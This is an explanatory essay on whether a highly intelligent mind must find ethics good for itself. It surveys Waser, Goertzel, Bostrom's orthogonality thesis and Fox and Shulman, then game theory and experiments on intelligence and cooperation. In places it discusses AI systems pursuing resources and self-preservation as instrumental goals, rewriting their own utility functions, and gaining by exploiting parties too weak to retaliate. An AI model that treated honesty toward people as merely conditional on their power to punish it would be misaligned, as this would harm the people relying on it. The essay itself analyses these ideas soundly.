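# Whether a highly intelligent mind must understand the value of ethics to its own long-term wellbeing

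## The claim and the steps it depends on

Philosophers have asked since antiquity whether treating other people well is good for the person who does it. Plato devoted much of the *Republic* to the question. In a newer version of the argument, some writers hold that any sufficiently intelligent mind will recognize that ethics serves its own long-term wellbeing, and will see this more clearly as it becomes more capable. Critics reply that an intelligent mind will also notice when acting ethically does not benefit it, that a very powerful one may not need anyone's goodwill, and that a mind can understand morality without caring about it.

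General intelligence is the ability to reach goals and solve problems across many kinds of situation, rather than skill at one game or trade. Wellbeing is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. A prudential reason is a reason to act that is based on the agent's own wellbeing, such as a smoker's reason to quit for the sake of their health. Something has instrumental value when it is a means to something else, as money is. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and it need not be the agent's own wellbeing. A mother who works two jobs to put her daughter through university may get what she wants but have a worse life as a result.

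An agent acts selfishly when it pursues its own benefit and disregards what others lose by it. It acts altruistically when it gives something up to benefit others, whatever its further motive. It acts from enlightened self-interest when it pursues its own long-term benefit, taking into account how people will treat it later if it treats them badly now. A shopkeeper who refunds a doubtful claim to keep a customer is acting both altruistically, by this definition, and from enlightened self-interest.

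### Waser's version

The AI researcher Mark Waser made one of the boldest versions of the claim in *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics* (2008) and restated it in *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self* (2014). He was responding to Steve Omohundro, who had argued from microeconomic theory that systems with goals tend to develop the same few drives whatever the goals are, because resources and self-protection help with nearly any goal. Omohundro concluded that AIs without explicit goals to the contrary would probably pursue resources the way human sociopaths do. Waser offered human beings as the counterexample. He wrote that an intelligence with adequate foresight "is guaranteed to realize and take into account" that unconcern for others generally works only for a very short time, before "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches". His argument depends both on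 this threat of punishment and on the value of help, since an agent that never asks for help goes without whatever others could have done for it.

Days after the symposium, another AI researcher, Ben Goertzel, discussed the argument in a blog post, *Ethics as an Attractor* (2008). In mathematics, an attractor is a state that a changing system moves toward from any nearby state. Applied to ethics, the idea is that a society close to having cooperative norms will develop them, and that a society without them is unlikely to last. Goertzel cautioned that there may be other attractors, so a society that starts far from cooperation could settle into something quite different. He also doubted that the reasoning holds where some members are far more capable than the rest, an objection that critics have continued to raise.

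Waser replied under the post that slavery ended because it was less economically viable than cooperation, not because slaves revolted. He sees oppression as a bad long-term investment. But slaves in Saint-Domingue did end slavery by revolt, and ending it in the United States took a civil war. Oppression can also enrich the oppressors for two centuries before it becomes a losing investment, so foresight alone might not have stopped slaveholders.

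The claim about minds also doesn't follow directly from the attractor picture. An attractor is a property of a society, and its members may settle into cooperation without any of them having worked out that it benefits them. Similarly, Goertzel suggested that people learn ethics largely by imitation and reinforcement, so they may act ethically mostly out of unconscious habit and use deliberate thought to pursue their own advantage. If so, it is far from obvious that more deliberate thought would make anyone more ethical.

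Waser's word "guaranteed" makes the claim universal, so a single kind of intelligent mind that fails to see the long-term benefit of ethics to itself would refute it. The phrase "adequate foresight" could make the claim empty. If a mind counts as having adequate foresight only once it has seen that ethics benefits it, the claim is true by definition. Testing the claim requires a way to judge how intelligent a mind is without first checking whether it has become ethical.

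By 2014 Waser had qualified his position. He still held that many diverse agents do better than one immense one, and that sociability will therefore *eventually* beat sociopathy, even in an AI that nobody can threaten. But he allowed that a badly designed intelligence could stay sociopathic long enough to be a problem. He also wrote that humans are kept in check by their moral sense rather than their rationality, which often works against restraint. He proposed giving the machine moral emotions, such as guilt and shame, that it cannot edit out of itself, rather than relying on its foresight.

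### Four steps

Waser's sentence runs several assertions together, and the broader claim about capability adds one more:

1. Payoff: moral conduct serves the agent's own long-term interest.
2. Knowledge: a generally intelligent mind will come to know this.
3. Action: knowing it, the mind will act on it.
4. Growth: greater capability improves moral insight, most of all in complex situations.

A person can accept any one of these steps and reject the next. For example, a mechanic could bill customers for repairs their cars do not need. One observer grants that honest billing would earn him more over twenty years, but doubts he will ever find this out, since the customers who leave do not tell him why. A second is sure he knows this but expects him to pad bills anyway when the rent is due. A third grants that he knows it and acts on it, but denies that a cleverer mechanic would have more moral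 insight, since the cleverer one might only be better at telling which customers never check.

The payoff step is harder to defend under some definitions of morality than others. Waser uses the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's definition, in which morality functions "to suppress or regulate selfishness and make cooperative social life possible". On that definition, it is nearly a truism that a group gains from morality. But an individual member may do best by letting the others be moral, like a tax evader who uses the roads that other people's taxes pay for. Goertzel sets a stricter test. In his sense, an agent has an ethics only if it can choose whether to follow an ethical code, can reason about what it would have done without the code, and does things for others that it would not otherwise have done. The shopkeeper's refund fails this test because he would have paid it anyway for the sake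 of trade. A defender of the payoff step who accepts Goertzel's definition therefore has to show that an agent benefits from ethical behavior that goes beyond shrewd business.

"Interest" is ambiguous too. Waser's villagers threaten an agent's plans, whatever they are, so moral conduct helps the agent reach its goals. Whether it also makes the agent's life go better is a separate question, and some systems may have no wellbeing to improve. The systems theorist Francis Heylighen, in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), traces the difference between good and bad to the fact that living things must keep themselves going or die. On his account, large language models, the text-trained programs behind current chatbots, have no drive to keep themselves going. They produce outputs for other people, and their goals come from the user's request. If he is right, they have no long-term interest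 for moral conduct to serve, and the argument from self-interest does not apply to them. That would not settle whether it applies to a system deliberately built to preserve itself.

The knowledge step and the growth step both depend on what intelligence means. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) examines a distinction that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon drew between instrumental and general intelligence. Instrumental intelligence is skill at achieving goals. General intelligence, when they apply the term to machines far beyond human level, means outperforming people in virtually every domain, which might include moral reflection. The knowledge step requires only instrumental intelligence, because whether honesty benefits a mind is a question about means. Instrumental intelligence doesn't support the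 growth step. Someone who defines intelligence broadly enough to include good moral judgement secures the growth step by definition, but must then argue that the minds in question will be intelligent in that sense.

Häggström also observes that working out which instrumental goals to pursue is a hallmark of intelligence. The usual list includes self-preservation, self-improvement and acquiring resources. Waser reasons similarly and thinks the goodwill of others belongs on the list. The two camps largely agree that an intelligent mind will discover what helps it, but disagree about whether being good to others helps it, and for how long.

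One can also accept the growth step and still reject the action step. The philosopher Nick Bostrom does so in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He allows that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit", but he holds that its designers would have to specify its original motivations. He later generalized this caution in his orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Dung, in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, likewise expects that a superintelligent system with bad final goals would usually keep them, however good its capacity for moral judgement. By contrast, according to *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), the philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer hope that the capacity for instrumental reason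 might itself lead to real moral insight.

A more popular argument for the growth step is historical. The survey *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) describes how some writers extrapolate to benevolent machines from the observation that people became less violent and more inclusive as they advanced culturally and intellectually. Even if the observation is correct, these societies also acquired courts, police and wealth as they became more learned, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to intelligence.

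Greater capability is supposed to matter most in complex situations because foresight has more to contribute there. A child needs little foresight to know not to hit her brother, but a decision that affects thousands of people, some of them decades later, requires much more. Such decisions also involve conflicting values. Heylighen points out that even somebody buying a household product may care about its sustainability, safety, looks and price, and that nobody can say whether sustainability should count three times as much as safety or only one and a half times. More capability would surely help a mind trace consequences, but it is less clear that it would help the mind decide how much weight to give each value.

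### What "understanding" covers

A mind can understand ethics in at least three senses. A mechanic, for example, may be able to predict what others will call wrong, such as that his customers would call a padded bill theft. He may also know when moral conduct benefits him, and so which bills he could pad without losing trade. Or he may understand that padding is wrong because it takes money from people by abusing their trust, when they know nothing about engines and have little choice but to trust him. Only the third is moral understanding, which means grasping what is right and why.

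A person can have some of these abilities without the others. A good swindler is an expert on what looks honest, and often on when honesty is to his advantage, since the early stages of a fraud may require a lot of it. A person may also see exactly why a lie would be wrong and have no idea whether telling it would ever harm her.

The knowledge step requires only that the mind know when moral conduct benefits it, while the growth step is about moral understanding. Evidence that capable minds are good at predicting moral opinion gives some support to the knowledge step, because people tend to punish what they call wrong. It does not by itself show that those minds understand morality.

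Even so, Heylighen gives a good reason to take prediction seriously. He notes that treating others well requires understanding what they would count as being well. People find it obvious that others dislike pain, insult, exclusion and hunger, but a machine starts without this knowledge. He argues that language models have since acquired it because they learn from text in which human values are implicit everywhere. This most directly supports the claim that the models can tell what people value. Heylighen thinks more follows, because a mind without values could not pick out what is relevant from an endless range of options. But he also says the real challenge is to ensure that these models apply the ethical values they have learned, which implies that learning them is not enough.

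### Routes from intelligence to benevolence

Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman's *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (2010) distinguishes three ways intelligence might produce benevolence: direct instrumental motives, lasting benevolent dispositions, and valuing human welfare for its own sake. It concludes that in highly intelligent AI systems these routes are either insufficient or unlikely to arise unless somebody designs for them.

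An agent with a direct instrumental motive helps others because it expects something back. The transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon, who reported on a talk by Fox in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (2010), writes that this motive depends on others being able to monitor, punish and reward the agent. Waser's villagers with pitchforks illustrate this motive.

A lasting disposition works differently. Suppose that a lender cannot watch her borrowers. She will prefer one who would repay even if he could safely default, and will refuse one who decides each month whether repaying benefits him. The borrower therefore gains by being reliable, as long as she can tell that he is. LessWrong's *Benevolence* (2012), an article that Fox helped to edit for a community site on rationality and AI, says that people can win future cooperation by signalling real altruism only so far as they can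 make their true motives evident. The disposition must also last, since the lender would gain nothing from one that the borrower could drop as soon as default became safe. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a similar case in which an artificial general intelligence might have an instrumental reason to rewrite its utility function, the rule by which it ranks outcomes, because a different rule would make it better at cooperating and bargaining. The agent would then have a self-interested reason to stop basing every decision on self-interest.

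An agent that values others for their own sake does not need the payoff step. It would go on caring about them even if moral conduct turned out to be bad for it, so a mind could become benevolent this way whether or not the claim about its own wellbeing is true. The LessWrong article credits Immanuel Kant with describing how people come to value benevolence in its own right. It also gives a reason to doubt that a powerful machine would make the same shift: an agent that changes its goals generally becomes less likely to achieve the goals it has now. The agent that Miller and colleagues have in mind could be an exception, because it would change its goals in order to better achieve its current ones.

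Cannon instead objected that people, and even existing computer programs, have competing goals that adjust their behaviour to the context, and he asked whether an inflexible mind would deserve to be called superintelligent. This risks settling the question by definition, much as "adequate foresight" did. His other example is more useful. Fox had used the human treatment of horses to show the limits of instrumental benevolence, and Cannon replied by pointing to the growing influence of the animal rights movement. Horses can do almost nothing to reward or punish the people who campaign for them, so the movement is poor evidence that benevolence benefits those who practise it. It is better evidence that some people come to value animals for the animals' own sake.

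## How repeated dealings make cooperation pay

Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to study when the payoff step holds. In this game, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The name comes from the mathematician Albert Tucker's story about two prisoners who each gain by confessing against the other.

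### A single round

Suppose two collectors, Ana and Ben, agree to swap stamps by post. Each can send the stamps (cooperate) or send an empty envelope (defect). Their payoffs are:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana cooperates** | 3 each | Ana 0, Ben 5 |
| **Ana defects** | Ana 5, Ben 0 | 1 each |

If Ben sends his stamps, Ana gets 3 for sending hers and 5 for cheating. If Ben cheats, she gets 0 for sending hers and 1 for cheating. Each of them does better by cheating, whatever the other does, so they both cheat and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by sending their stamps.

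Greater intelligence would only help Ana see sooner that she does better by defecting, because she needs to know only her own payoffs to work that out. Acting in turn doesn't help either. David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. The farmer who gets help today will have no reason to return it tomorrow. The other can foresee this, so neither helps and both lose their harvests.

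The players need not be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that people with any goals can do worse when each pursues them rationally than if none of them did. Two charities could face this dilemma if each spends its donations trying to out-advertise the other. The payoffs therefore measure how far players get what they want, not how well their lives go.

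### When the players meet again

Now suppose that Ana and Ben swap stamps every month, and neither knows which swap will be the last. Ben cooperates until Ana defects once, and then he defects forever. Game theorists call this strategy GRIM.

How much this threat matters to Ana depends on the discount factor *d*, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how much the next round counts compared with this one. A low *d* can mean she is impatient or the swaps will probably end soon, and the mathematics is the same either way. If she cares as much about next month as about this one, but there is a 10% chance each time that the swaps end, *d* = 0.9.

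If Ana always cooperates, she gets 3 in every round, which is worth

3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3/(1 − *d*).

If she defects now, she gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, because Ben never cooperates again and her best reply is to keep defecting. That is worth

5 + *d* + *d*² + … = 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*).

Cooperation is at least as good when 3/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, and so

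*d* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Ana gains 2 by cheating now and loses 2 in every round after that. At *d* = 0.5, all the later rounds together count as much as the present one, so the gain and the loss cancel out. Cheating later instead makes no difference, because she faces the same choice every month as long as *d* stays the same.

At *d* = 0.9, lasting cooperation is worth 30 to her and defection 14. At *d* = 0.3, cooperation is worth about 4.3 and defection about 5.4. Ben makes the same threat in both cases, but in the second the swaps will probably end before she loses much from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions, as an everyday example of the same effect, that customers tend to tip better in local restaurants than in distant ones.

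Cooperation is harder to sustain when punishment is gentler. Under tit for tat, Ben would cooperate in the first round and then copy whatever Ana did in the round before. Ana could alternate between cheating and cooperating, for payoffs of 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. That beats steady cooperation unless *d* is at least 2/3. At *d* = 0.6, then, steady cooperation would be Ana's better choice under GRIM but not under tit for tat.

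The other is an unusually large temptation. Suppose that *d* = 0.9 and that, just once, Ben is due to send a stamp so rare that Ana would get more than 21 by cheating him. Cooperating is still worth 30 to her, but cheating is now worth more than 30, because she gets more than 21 from the stamp and 9 from the poor rounds that follow. A relationship long enough to protect Ben from ordinary temptations may therefore not protect him from this one.

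### What intelligence can change

If Ana looks only one month ahead, she compares 5 with 3 and cheats, even at *d* = 0.9, where cheating leaves her 16 worse off overall. Better foresight would correct this mistake, and to that extent Waser is right that unconcern for others usually works only for a short time.

But foresight would also correct the opposite mistake. If Ana is honest out of habit at *d* = 0.3, doing the sum will show her that she would gain by cheating. Foresight helps her find the better option. Which option is better depends on how long the relationship will last and on what Ben can do to her. She can look for partners who will be around for years, but she cannot make Ben keep collecting stamps after he has lost interest.

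Intelligence can also improve memory and recognition, which conditional cooperation requires. Ana can reward or punish Ben for what he did last time only if she remembers it and can tell him apart from other collectors.

Telling errors from betrayal is just as important. Suppose Ben's stamps get lost in the post. If both collectors play GRIM, their cooperation ends for good. If both play tit for tat, Ana punishes Ben, he punishes her for that, and they keep taking turns until another accident interrupts the pattern. Over a long game with occasional errors, their average payoff falls to (5 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2.25, the same as if each chose every move by tossing a coin.

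One remedy is to forgive some defections at random. The political scientist Per Molander worked out how often a player can do this without making it profitable for others to exploit them. His formula takes the smaller of two numbers, which for these payoffs are 1 − (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 1/3 and (3 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 1/2. Ana can therefore safely forgive about one defection in three. She would do better if she could find out whether the post office was to blame, because then she could forgive all the accidents without also forgiving betrayals.

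### Axelrod's tournaments

So far Ana has known Ben's strategy. In about 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod studied what works when players do not know whom they are facing. He invited people to submit computer programs, each of which played the repeated game against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won the first tournament, which had 14 entries. Axelrod then held a second tournament and sent its entrants the results of the first. It had 63 entries, and tit for tat won again.

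A program playing tit for tat never scores more than its opponent in a match, because it is never the first to defect. It won by reaching good joint results with many different opponents. Axelrod said it succeeded because it is never the first to defect, retaliates promptly, forgives and is easy to understand. He also advised players not to be envious, since outscoring an individual opponent earns them nothing in itself.

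The tournament conditions favored cooperation, though. In the second tournament, a game had a 0.00346 chance of ending after any given move, which corresponds to a *d* of about 0.997. This easily met the condition for cooperation, so the results showed more about how to cooperate than about whether to cooperate at all.

Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving code running again and repeated the second tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the time and a more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won 31%, so Axelrod might have announced a different winner by chance. Programs cooperated in 75% of moves on average, partly because many entrants knew how tit for tat had done and designed their programs to cooperate with it. When the researchers reversed 1% of moves at random, cooperation fell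 to 65%, Borufsen's program came tenth, and tit for tat finished below it.

Knight and colleagues also ran a tournament with 209 newer strategies added. It is the closest these tournaments come to testing whether more capable players cooperate more. Researchers had used computers to train 11 of the top 16 programs, adjusting them over many games to score well. The best of Axelrod's original entries came 16th. The trained programs in the top 16 cooperated in 70–79% of moves, against an average of 63% for the whole field. They cooperated strongly with one another, but Knight and colleagues note that the winners appear to have exploited weaker strategies. So the more capable programs cooperated more than most, but also more selectively.

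Familiarity with their opponents may explain part of these programs' success. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, trained them against more than 170 known opponents, many of which the programs met again in later tournaments. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, compared 195 strategies across thousands of tournaments and found none that did well in all of them. Successful strategies tended to cooperate about as often as the strategies around them. If that holds outside these simulations, a clever newcomer to a trade where dishonesty is common will do well by being fairly dishonest too.

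Players that can recognize their partners can also treat outsiders worse. In a 2004 tournament, a team from the University of Southampton submitted more than half of the 223 entries. Its programs identified one another by a code in their opening moves. Most of them then let one favored program exploit them and defected against everybody else to lower the scores of its rivals. The favored program won. In an evolving population, programs that sacrifice their own scores like this would soon die out, but a group could still gain by cooperating internally and defecting against outsiders. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, found that some strategies trained to survive in a population evolved such a code without anyone designing it.

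### Reputation and the choice of partners

Many dealings happen only once. A landlord who unfairly keeps a departing tenant's deposit has nothing more to lose from that tenant, but he may lose future tenants who hear about it. Game theorists use the term indirect reciprocity for treating somebody well or badly because of how that person treated others. It gives people who care about their reputation a reason to cooperate even with someone they will never deal with again.

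The earlier calculation needs only a small change. Suppose that Ana never swaps with the same collector twice. If she has cheated before, each new partner has a chance *q* of having heard about it. Those who have heard defect against her, and the rest cooperate. Once she has cheated, she can go on cheating and expect 5 − 4*q* per round, and the condition for cooperation becomes

*d* × *q* ≥ 0.5.

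Here *d* is the weight of her next swap with anyone. If everybody hears about her cheating, this condition is the same as the old one. At *d* = 0.9, at least 56% of future partners must hear of it for cooperation to be worthwhile, and cheating that nobody hears about does her no later harm. People must also learn why someone defected, or else those who punished Ana would get a reputation for cheating too.

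Partners can also choose to deal with someone else. The philosopher Brian Skyrms modeled a population in which some players always cooperate, others always defect, and all of them gradually learn whom to choose as partners. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, everyone ends up choosing cooperators. A defector still wins any single game against a cooperator, but defectors play less often because nobody chooses them, so they earn less overall. If players can also change their strategies, the outcome depends on the payoffs, the starting mix and how fast strategies and partner choices change, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

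Intelligent agents can also change the rules. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant wrote that even a nation of devils could solve the problem of founding a state, if they were intelligent. Each devil wants laws for his own protection but would secretly like to exempt himself from them. Kant thought they could design a constitution under which their bad intentions hold one another in check, so that in public they behave as if they had none. In Ana and Ben's game, a court that fined each defector 3 would make cooperation the better choice even in a single round. Cheating an honest partner would bring 2 instead of 5, and cheating another cheat would bring −2 instead of 1.

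This is probably the best argument that intelligence promotes good conduct among the selfish. Ana cannot make her partners stay longer by thinking harder, but a whole society can create penalties that don't depend on anyone staying. Still, somebody has to pay for the court and staff it honestly, and each of Kant's devils would prefer to leave that to the others. The devils would also have a prudential reason to obey the law but no reason to care about anyone it fails to protect.

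### Unfair bargains and known endings

When *d* is high enough, cooperation is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. But there are many other equilibria. According to a result in game theory called the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any arrangement that gives each of them more than constant mutual defection would.

Some of these arrangements are exploitative. Suppose Ana announces that she will cheat every second month, that Ben must send his stamps every month, and that she will never cooperate again if he fails to. She gets 4 per round on average and he gets 1.5. Ben has reason to accept, because he would get only 1 per round if he refused. At *d* = 0.9, keeping to the bargain is worth about 14.2 to him even at the start of a month when she is due to cheat, while refusing is worth only 10. If he is sure that she means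 it, better foresight will make him more willing to submit.

Constant mutual defection is also an equilibrium. Among people who always cheat, Ana only loses by sending stamps. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed in 1992 how much the starting point can matter. They simulated populations in which successful strategies spread and each player responded, with some randomness, to its opponent's last move. Most populations ended up defecting permanently, except when one of the initial strategies was very close to tit for tat. That strategy survived in small numbers until the defectors had run out of victims, then spread, and finally gave way to a more forgiving one. This supports Goertzel's warning about societies that start far from cooperation.

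The political scientists Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak asked how large an invading group must be to displace an established strategy. No strategy can resist every invading group as large as its own. As *d* approaches 1, strategies that never defect first and always retaliate come as close to that limit as possible. This makes cooperation among retaliators unusually hard to dislodge once a society has it, but doesn't explain how a society comes to cooperate in the first place.

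Cooperation can also break down when both sides know which round will be the last. If Ana and Ben know that they will swap exactly twelve times, they have no reason to cooperate in the twelfth round. Both can see this, so nothing they do in the eleventh can affect the twelfth, and they have no reason to cooperate in the eleventh either. The same argument applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

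Real people rarely behave like this. In 1950 Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, and the pair did not defect every time. John Nash, commenting on the experiment, thought people could not be expected to reason backward through a hundred moves. Later work showed that players can cooperate until near the end if each thinks there is even a small chance that the other is playing tit for tat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it may seem unfortunate to explain our ability to cooperate by gaps in what we know or can work out.

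This is a problem for the view that intelligence always favors cooperation, because perfect reasoners who knew each other to be perfect reasoners would do worse here than ordinary people. But the argument applies only if both players know when their dealings will end, and in most relationships they don't. A shopkeeper can be certain that he will never serve the same customer a trillion times and still not know which sale will be the last.

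### Extortion and generosity

Ana's unfair bargain worked because she announced it and Ben believed her. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) showed that a player can extort without announcing anything. The strategies they found fix a relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the opponent does.

In one example, Ana cooperates with probability 7/8 after a round in which both cooperated, 7/16 after Ben alone defected, 3/8 after she alone defected, and never after both defected. Whatever Ben does, her average gain above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 will be twice his. If he always defects, both average about 1. If he raises his own score, he raises hers by twice as much, and his best reply is to cooperate every time. He then averages 2.25 and she averages 3.5, which is more than she could get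 from honest swapping.

Here the player with more insight uses it to take more than a fair share from a player who only adapts. Once the adapting player understands this, he can refuse to cooperate until he is offered better terms. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or reject it, leaving both worse off.

Extortioners gain nothing, however, when they meet each other. Each enforces a gain twice the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero. As a successful strategy spreads through a population, the players using it meet one another more often, so extortion undermines its own success. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012) concluded in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* that extortion cannot be the end result of evolution, though it can help cooperation get started by displacing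 constant defectors. In their simulations, populations of more than about ten players spent almost no time near extortionate strategies.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that the same mathematics also allows generous strategies, which do much better. A generous player cooperates fully with anyone who cooperates, and when cooperation breaks down, accepts a larger loss than the opponent's. In all but very small populations, evolution favored such strategies, and players spent more than 100 times longer near the most durable ones than expected by chance. But even generous players must punish opponents who don't cooperate. In a population of 100, the opponent must lose at least about half as much as the generous player does, or other strategies can take over.

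In 2012, Stewart and Plotkin ran a tournament of 19 strategies that included the two physicists' extortionate and generous strategies. The extortionate one won the second-most matches but had the second-lowest total score, while the generous one won very few matches and had the highest total.

Experiments with people mostly support this. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched participants with either an extortionate or a generous partner. The extortioners outscored every person they played but earned less than the generous partners did, because people withheld cooperation from them even when it cost money to do so. People's willingness to act against their own immediate interest partly protected them, but this protection is not reliable. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform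 generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, report that extortion can also earn more than generosity.

Greater intelligence might also remove extortion's main weakness. According to *The Art of War*, a paper on strategies with longer memories, Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze found that strategies of Press and Dyson's kind are generally unstable in populations but can succeed if players can identify their opponents. Extortioners who recognized one another could cooperate among themselves and extort everyone else. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund write that extortion can allow a host species to enslave the smaller organisms that live inside it, a case in which the two sides already belong to separate populations.

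The mathematics therefore supports conditional cooperation with those who can respond. In the original calculation, Ana cooperates because Ben can reduce what she gets in each future round from 3 to 1. If Ben were too weak to retaliate or leave, she would get 5 in every round by cheating and 3 by cooperating, so cheating would be better for her however patient she was.

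## Whether more intelligent people cooperate more

A player with foresight will cooperate when a relationship is likely to last and cheat when it is likely to end soon. If intelligence improves foresight, people who score well on intelligence tests should follow this pattern more closely than others.

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos tested this with 792 students in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2016), which the *Journal of Political Economy* published in 2019. The students first took a test that involved completing visual patterns. Two days later, they played repeated games for money. In the main sessions, higher scorers played only with each other, and so did lower scorers. The researchers did not tell the students how they had formed the groups, and hardly anyone guessed.

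In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators got 48 points each and two defectors got 25 each. If only one player defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12. After each round there was a 75% chance of another round with the same partner; otherwise the game ended and everyone moved on to a new partner. The higher and lower scorers cooperated about equally often in the first five games. By the end, the higher scorers were cooperating 80–90% of the time and the lower scorers about 40%.

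The researchers also ran a version with only a 50% chance of another round. Cooperation was low in both groups, except in one session of higher scorers, where it rose. So the higher scorers' cooperation depended on the circumstances.

With these payoffs, the threat of permanent retaliation makes cooperation worthwhile at any discount factor above 0.08, so it could have worked in both versions. But this assumes that the partner is willing to cooperate. Suppose that some players always defect and the rest cooperate until their partner defects. Cooperating then earns more than always defecting only if the cooperators make up at least 16% of the group in the longer games, or 38% in the shorter ones. By Proto and colleagues' estimates, about 40% of the higher scorers were cooperating conditionally by the end of the shorter games, so the two strategies earned almost the same. Among the lower scorers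 the share was 23%, so constant defection earned more.

In the longer games, 44% of the lower scorers were still always defecting by the end, although they would have earned about a quarter more by cooperating conditionally. This supports the knowledge step, at least for a simple game that people can play dozens of times.

### Games with and without a temptation

Proto and colleagues also had sorted groups play three other games, each with a 75% chance of another round. In the stag hunt, both players get 48 if both take a risk, but a player who takes it alone gets nothing. Playing safe always pays 25. In the battle of the sexes, both players get nothing unless one accepts 25 so that the other can have 48. The fair solution is to take turns. The third game adds a compromise that pays each player 48. If only one player grabs more, that player gets 52 and the other gets 12. If both do, they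 get 10 each.

| Game | Immediate gain from breaking a working arrangement | Did the groups diverge? | How often players broke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 points | Yes | 2.5% |
| Battle of the sexes with compromise | 4 points | Yes | 7.4% |
| Stag hunt | None | No | 0.8% |
| Battle of the sexes | None | Not in earnings, though higher scorers took turns more often | 1.9% |

Higher and lower scorers behaved differently when players could gain something now but would lose more later. Lower scorers were more likely to defect just after both players had cooperated. The difference in each round was small, but it added up because each defection gave the partner a reason to stop cooperating.

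Proto and colleagues compare these lapses to goal neglect, in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it. In one test, people read out letters from one side of a display and are supposed to switch sides when a certain sign appears. People with lower intelligence scores more often ignore the sign, even though they know what it means.

The researchers count any defection right after mutual cooperation as an error, because none of the strategies they identified includes it. But some players may have wanted the extra two points. Either way, the gain was not worth the risk, because if the partner then stopped cooperating for good, the defector could expect an average of about 31 points a round for the rest of the game instead of 48.

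### Errors and harsher strategies

In a second experiment, by Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (*Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, 2022), 214 people in Heidelberg played the longer prisoner's dilemma. About half played in groups sorted by score and the rest in mixed groups. Over the first 20 games, higher scorers playing among themselves cooperated about 10% more often than the mixed groups did, and lower scorers playing among themselves about 22% less often. After that, the higher scorers no longer cooperated more than the mixed groups, but the lower scorers still cooperated less. Lower scorers were quicker to learn to cooperate when they played with higher scorers.

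This confirms the earlier result in another country, although the same researchers ran both experiments. The gap was smaller by the end, when a little over 20% of the separated lower scorers were still always defecting, about half the share in the first experiment.

The researchers distinguish two kinds of error. A player may lose track of the strategy, for example by forgetting that a partner has started cooperating again, or may know what to do but press the wrong button. Higher scorers made fewer errors of both kinds, and everyone made fewer with practice.

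Errors also make constant defection relatively more attractive, because two players who keep punishing each other's mistakes gain less from cooperating. In the researchers' model, harsher strategies spread as errors become more common, and if errors are common enough, only constant defection survives. Consistent with this, higher scorers in the experiment's mixed groups were less willing than those playing among themselves to cooperate with someone who had just defected against them.

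People respond differently when they know that a mistake was nobody's fault. In other experiments, the experimenter sometimes reversed players' choices at random, and players became more forgiving. A partner's carelessness is different because punishment might make the partner more careful.

The higher scorers do not seem to have exploited the others. In the mixed groups of the first experiment, both the higher-scoring and lower-scoring halves earned more as the session went on, and their earnings converged. But these players did not know how their partners had scored. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues) found that people cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma when they knew each other's intelligence, because higher scorers trusted lower-scoring partners less. In one version of the battle of the sexes, higher scorers also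 tried to force the outcome they preferred. So although intelligence helps people cooperate with equals, it can also make them suspicious or domineering toward people they know to be less able.

### Pairs and universities

*Average player traits as predictors of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel, 2014) reports an experiment in which 167 people at George Mason University, without being sorted first, each played ten rounds with one partner. A person's test score did not reliably predict how often that person cooperated, but a pair's average score did predict how often both cooperated in the same round. Both players cooperated in 22% of rounds overall, and the researchers estimate that this would rise to about 32% if both scored one standard deviation above average.

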